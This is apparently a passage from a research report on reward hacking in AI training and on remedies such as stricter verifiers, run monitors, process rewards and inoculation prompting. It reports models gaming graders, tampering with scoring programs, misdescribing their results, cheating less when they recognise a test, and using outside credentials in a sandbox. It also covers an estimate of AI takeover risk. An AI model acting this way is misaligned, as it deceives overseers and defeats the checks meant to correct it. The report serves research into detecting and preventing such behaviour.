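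peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

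The line hardly affected the older model but cut the newer one's cheating by about four-fifths. Four days earlier, peralice had written that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously being tested.

peralice calls the work "very tentative". It took a couple of days and, because such tests are expensive, covered a single honeypot, which peralice chose because it had given the most telling result in the earlier work. An effect picked out in this way is likely to be larger than average. The post's original title called the model "Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice changed it after a reader's comment raised doubts.

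Fable 5.2 also behaved less well outside the obvious honeypots. On a benchmark that peralice's group is developing, it cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. In some of those cases, which at first looked like grader errors, Fable had described its solutions inaccurately, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. In an ordinary programming task with a known flaw, it tuned its solution to the test examples and moved work outside the part of the program that the scorer timed. peralice concluded that Fable exploits weak graders and overstates its results about as often as Opus 5.5.

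A falling cheating rate can therefore mean that models have become more honest or that they have become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model cheats in 7 per cent of the scenarios it recognises as tests and 34 per cent of the others. If it recognises half of all the scenarios as tests, its measured cheating rate will be 20.5 per cent. If a later version recognises nine in ten, the rate will drop to 9.7 per cent, even though the model is no more honest in real work than before.

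The added line does not prove that Fable 5.2 was seeking reward, either. A model that wanted to do what its users intended might take the statement that the benchmark measured behaviour as a hint that they cared about honest work. Højmark and colleagues set the grader against another authority because of this same ambiguity. A fairer test would include a statement that the benchmark rewards finishing by any means while the user wants an honest attempt, though a model as alert as Fable 5.2 might recognise that as a test as well.

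Anthropic's figures also show that awareness of tests is increasing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Anthropic used tools that read its internal vectors to judge whether it treated a situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that they found this in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how the choices changed. Without knowing whether the model behaved better or worse, and by how much, outsiders cannot correct the safety results for this effect.

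### How worried to be

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. A model that has learned to aim at its grader has no reason to behave well once the grader can no longer catch or affect it.

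The experiments with o3 support the first part of this argument, that training can teach a model to put satisfying the grader ahead of doing what its developers want. They provide much weaker evidence for the rest. Breaking a promise about a file-editing tool is much less extreme than taking power, and none of these experiments could establish when that might happen. Christiano's estimate is an expert's judgement about how far the trend will go and whether developers will correct it in time.

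Anthropic gave a more reassuring assessment of its own model that month, rating the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). In a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running programs, the model used files or credentials from outside in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, an earlier model. The drop is encouraging, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

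## Changing the training so that shortcuts stop paying

Training strengthens a shortcut only when the shortcut earns a reward, so the most direct remedy is a verifier that rejects it. In the train puzzles, the verifier did this by renaming the objects, and the model that Helff and colleagues trained with that check did not learn to list the trains. But few tasks allow such a simple check, and developers often don't know which shortcut to look for.

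### Stricter verifiers

A coding agent should not be able to tamper with the tests that decide its reward, or pass new tests by breaking what it built earlier. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep extending their own programs, guards against both. The tests for each step run in a separate container (an isolated environment) on a copy of the agent's files, and most of them also recheck features from earlier steps. The agent earns a reward of 1 only if every check passes. When the task is to make a program faster, the reward is

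r = c × v

where c is 1 if the outputs are correct and v is 1 if the agent's speed-up beats that of a reference solution. A program that is fast but wrong earns nothing.

A strict verifier does harm if the task is faulty. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen team (June 2026) found coding tasks whose descriptions were only a few words long or referred to private chat messages. Some tests checked something unrelated to the description, and others required a program to reproduce a typo. A model can hardly ever pass such tests by working honestly, and shortcuts spread fastest during training on tasks where honest attempts fail.

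The team built an AI agent that explores each task and judges whether the description is clear and the tests match it. Its best version had an F1 score of 81 per cent against people's labels on whether the tests match, which is the harder question. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that are flagged. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved, so training methods that concentrate on unsolved problems may be favouring broken ones. A model trained only on approved tasks did better on two benchmarks than one trained without the filter, and about as well on a third.

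A verifier that works well at first may become less reliable as training continues. People usually find a solution easier to check than to produce, but the Qwen team argues that coding agents are making checking the harder task. Users never fully write down what they want, and they often notice an omission only when they see a program that gets it wrong. Training then widens the gap between what the verifier checks and what the user wants, because the model learns to exploit whatever the verifier misses. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only part of what the user wants. AI judges cover more but are easier to exploit, and expert reviewers are too slow and expensive for training. The team concludes that developers have to keep rebuilding the verifier as the model improves.

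Its own coding agents illustrate the problem. After the team removed later history from the repositories and cut off the internet for tasks that didn't need it, 60 per cent of all runs passed. Runs in which an agent tampered with the scoring program passed 41 per cent of the time, but those in which an agent retrieved a published solution passed 72 per cent. Only 4 per cent of runs used this second shortcut, but training would tend to make it more common.

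The team therefore added a monitor that reads the record of each run, including commands, network access and edits. If the record matches a known shortcut, the program reduces the reward. At intervals, an AI reviewer looks through recent runs for new shortcuts and adds them to the list. These are the averages over three benchmarks:

| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
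| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The ordinary pass rate fell by almost 8 points, so a developer who looked only at that rate would have rejected the monitor. However, the same monitor both shaped the training and classified the passes, so a pass that used a shortcut missing from its list would count as clean.

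Tests cannot measure how a web page looks or responds. When the team used an AI judge that read the code and looked at screenshots, models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. A judge that clicked through the page in a browser avoided this problem. The team also tried using an AI agent to evaluate whole programs. Early versions read the code without running it, fixed bugs before grading, or dismissed failing tests as acceptable behaviour. With better instructions, the evaluator picked the best of up to four programs 67.4 per cent of the time, up from 57.9 per cent, but even more detailed instructions lowered this to 59.6 per cent.

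### Rewarding the steps

A verifier that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a solution whose mistakes cancel out. Suppose a baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, sells 18 and packs the rest into bags of 5. The baker fills 6 bags, because 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 18 = 30 and 30 ÷ 5 = 6. A model might instead write 4 × 12 = 46, 46 − 18 = 30 and 30 ÷ 5 = 6. The multiplication result is 2 too low and the subtraction error adds 2 back, so the final answer is still right.

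An outcome reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward scores the steps, for instance as

R_process = correct steps / all steps

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, combine the two with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

R = λ × R_process + (1 − λ) × R_outcome

| Solution | Outcome reward | Process reward | Mixed, λ = 0.5 | Mixed, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
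| All steps correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two errors that cancel | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| One slip, in the last step | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

When the weight λ is below 0.75, the flawed solution with the right answer earns more than the one with the better reasoning. Above 0.75, the reverse is true.

In 2022, before reasoning models existed, Uesato and colleagues compared rewards for final answers with rewards for reasoning steps on mathematics word problems. Palandye and colleagues report that training on answers alone needed fewer labels but often produced unreliable reasoning, and that feedback on the steps greatly reduced the errors. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had people label individual steps and trained a process reward model on the labels. Ye and colleagues report that this model was much better at picking correct solutions from a set of samples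 than one trained on final answers.

Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so later researchers had a model finish the solution several times from each step and labelled the step by how often the model reached the right answer. This partly brings back the original weakness, because a bad step gets a good label if the model often reaches the right answer anyway.

Palandye and colleagues trained a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters on grade-school problems, comparing its steps with those of a reference solution. The model solved 63.7 per cent of the test problems when trained with the process reward alone and 53.8 per cent with the outcome reward alone, but the process reward alone led to sound reasoning less often. In a sample of 45 problems, the reasoning was logically sound in 10 cases with the process reward, 18 with the outcome reward, and 27 with a mixture that gave the process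 reward 90 per cent of the weight. The model trained with the process reward alone wrote too many steps and sometimes repeated itself. Comparing results with a reference also misses some errors, and would miss the one in the baker's second line because 30 is the expected number.

Developers can also use the steps only to withhold a reward. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, give a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and a judge finds the reasoning sound, and 0 otherwise:

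R = I(O) × I(C)

where I(O) is 1 for a correct outcome and I(C) is 1 for a consistent process. In their example, a model has to find the area of a circle with radius 2. It uses the formula for the circumference, 2πr, and still gets the correct 4π, because the two formulas agree when r = 2. Experts found lucky guesses of this kind in 17 per cent of the responses they examined.

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, once with this reward and once with an outcome reward, using the open model GPT-OSS-120B as the judge in both cases. Checking the reasoning raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 37.12 to 41.70 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 43.15 to 47.07 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter one. Although the larger model's average rose, its accuracy on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge in many fields, fell from 41.3 to 31.6 per cent. On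 the 2024 AIME, its accuracy rose from 28.9 to 37.1 per cent.

The judge recognised only 45.92 per cent of the lucky guesses in the PRIME benchmark. This figure probably understates how well it does on ordinary responses, because Wang and colleagues kept only cases on which the same judge's verdict varied over eight attempts. More accurate judges led to better models. Among five judges, accuracy on the benchmark accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in the trained models' performance.

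### How a model can game a judge of steps

A process reward model is itself a trained network with blind spots, which is one reason DeepSeek graded reasoning by fixed rules. It can give fluent reasoning a high score even when the reasoning is wrong. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe a problem that asks for the largest value of

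(wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²)

when all four numbers are positive. The answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. A model assumed that the four numbers were equal, which gives 0.75, and built a tidy argument on that assumption. The judge scored the solution 0.736, above the average of 0.643 for wrong solutions to the problem.

A model can also raise an average by adding easy steps. If a judge scores three steps at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, their average is 0.73. Adding seven trivial restatements, each scored at 0.99, raises the average to 0.91, although the weak step is still there. Ye and colleagues saw this padding when they added average step scores to the outcome reward. Responses became long and repetitive, and a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.3 per cent on five benchmarks, compared with 49.9 per cent when trained on the outcome reward alone. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026)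 optimised a judge's scores directly and found that the scores rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat. The judge's scores also matched correctness less well on harder problems, where guidance would be most useful.

Ye and colleagues' method, PROF, avoids much of this by using step scores to select training data. The model writes more responses than it trains on, for example 16 for every 8 used. Among the responses with correct answers, PROF keeps those with the highest average step scores and drops any that have only one step or far too many. It also balances the numbers of correct and incorrect responses as closely as it can. The reward still depends only on the final answer, so a fluent solution with a wrong answer gets no reward.

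With PROF, the same model averaged 51.7 per cent, or 51.0 per cent with a much smaller judge of 1.5 billion parameters. When the researchers applied the filter to responses from an untrained model, dropping the lower-scoring half of the correct responses removed 66 per cent of those with flawed reasoning, compared with the 50 per cent expected from dropping half at random. After training, Claude found flaws in 6 per cent of the PROF model's correct responses and 8 per cent of the ordinary model's. The reasoning therefore improved modestly, and the filter still favours whatever style the judge scores highly.

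Agrawal and colleagues consult the judge only when every sampled response to a question is wrong, because the verifier then gives GRPO no training signal. Each step gets credit for its own score and the scores of all later steps, relative to the group's average. A habit that raises every score by the same amount therefore brings no advantage, but a trick that only some responses use could still bring one.

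Rezaei Ravari and colleagues subtract the average score of the wrong responses from each wrong response's score, which cuts the bonus for the fluent mistake from 0.736 to 0.093. Their small model solved 74.9 per cent of MATH-500 problems, compared with 69.7 per cent for outcome-only training that sampled twice as many responses per problem.

### Checking how early the answer passes

A chain of thought may look like real reasoning even when the model used a shortcut. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models on mathematics problems whose ID numbers contained the answers. On a problem about the number of ways to arrange seven books under certain rules, a model wrote 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. The product is 96, but 48 was the correct answer and the number in the ID.

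Their detection method assumes that a shortcut takes less work than the task. They cut the chain of thought off at several points, make the model answer immediately, and record the average reward at each point. The response's score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the reasoning used. The score is close to 1 if the model can already pass after a tenth of its reasoning, and small if it needs nearly all of it. They flag a response as suspicious if its score exceeds the model's average from before training.

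Yu and colleagues cut reasoning short in a similar way, but they tracked the probability of the model's original answer. Tracking the reward also works when many different answers exploit the same flaw. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, for instance, the verifier accepted any negative number, and the model learned to put a minus sign in front of its answer.

For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the problems with revealing IDs, the method reached an F1 score of almost 1, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the chains of thought reached about 0.7. On programming tasks with leaked solutions, the method scored about 0.6, and a model that read the chains of thought scored less than 0.1. The method can also help developers find a loophole they don't know about. When the researchers sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model how the groups differed,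 it identified the ID numbers as the difference.

The method flags overthinking as well as shortcuts, because a model that keeps writing after finding the answer will also pass early. It will miss a shortcut that takes as much work as the task, and it is less sensitive if the model was already cheating before training. Penalising suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hide that reasoning, so developers should use such a detector to find faulty tasks and keep the detector out of the reward.

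### Permitting the exploit during training

Developers use inoculation prompting to limit what else a model learns from exploits that still earn a reward. They state in the training prompt that the exploit is allowed, then leave that statement out when they deploy the model. Because the exploit breaks no rule during training, rewarding it should do less to strengthen a general willingness to break rules. The method greatly reduced other misconduct in the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, and Anthropic has also used it in training its production models.

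Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that remedies of this kind can leave a model misbehaving only in certain contexts. They first tested a simpler remedy, diluting bad examples with good ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a harmful answer when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was on a fishing trip.

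Inoculation had a similar limitation. The misconduct returned when a prompt repeated the training statement or included a harmless statement of a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. The models had apparently associated the misconduct with the statement's form as well as with permission. Anthropic used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own responses and usually reasons first, whereas Dubiński and colleagues trained their models on fixed examples. When they also tested training on a model's own responses or including reasoning, the problem generally became smaller but did not disappear.

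*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a variant that marks such training with an invented word. Every prompt containing the word increased misconduct, and negating the statement often failed to prevent the increase, though the size of the effect varied widely between training runs. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible repair, which is to put the inoculation statement back into the prompt and train the model to give the same answers it gives without the statement.

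### Learning to hack from clean answers

A model can learn to hack even if its training contains no successful hacks. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with visible tests, one of which was wrong. They instructed the model in the prompt to pass the tests even if it had to special-case the wrong one, and it did so in 28 per cent of its responses. The researchers discarded the hacks and fine-tuned the model on only the honest solutions, with the instruction removed from the prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the model special-cased tests more often than before. When the researchers left the instruction in, fine-tuning on the same honest solutions made the model hack less.

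The most likely reason is that the honest solutions often came with reasoning about the tests. Half of the chains of thought mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. Without the instruction, the model learned to reason about passing tests unprompted, and sometimes acted on that reasoning. This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever led to it.

The researchers also considered subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though nothing in the text visibly shows it. Subliminal learning works best when both models start from the same base model, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same solutions. GPT-4o hacked more after this training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had already hacked often, hacked less, but still more than copies trained with the instruction left in. Subliminal learning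 therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Training on the solutions without the reasoning would be a more direct test.

The experiment used only 146 training examples, and the researchers do not think this effect explains why leading models hack. The experiment also suggests a remedy, which is to have a model write its responses under a prompt that discourages hacking, then train it on them under a prompt that permits hacking. The model then picks up less of the habit. Like inoculation, this depends on the training prompt being different from the prompt in use.

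### What the remedies cost and how they combine

Repairing tasks takes a lot of work at first, but developers can reuse the repaired tasks. The Qwen team's most accurate judge of tests took an average of 27 turns per assessment and assessed each task three times, or about 80 turns per task. A monitor still has to read every run, and someone has to keep looking for new shortcuts. This training may also lower a model's place on public leaderboards, since copied fixes no longer raise its score.

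PROF needs extra responses and a judge, but it uses less compute for training. Ye and colleagues roughly estimate that training on a response takes three times as much compute as generating it. Generating 16 responses and training on all of them takes as much compute as generating 64 responses (16 + 3 × 16). Generating 16, judging all of them and training on 8 takes as much as generating 56 (16 + 16 + 3 × 8), if judging a response takes as much compute as generating it. Cutting reasoning short requires several extra answers at every cut, but these are brief and no larger model has to read the reasoning. Inoculation only adds a statement to the prompt, though developers then have to test the model with many similar prompts.

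Most of the remedies can work together, because they act at different points in training. Developers can repair the tasks, monitor what agents do, and use step scores to choose among correct responses. Cutting the reasoning short may reveal loopholes to close, and inoculation may limit the harm from those that remain. But a monitor that helps set the reward is no longer an independent measure of success, so developers need another measure that isn't used in training. If they filter hacks out of responses written under an inoculation prompt, they should keep that prompt when they train on the rest, or the model may learn to hack from the clean responses.
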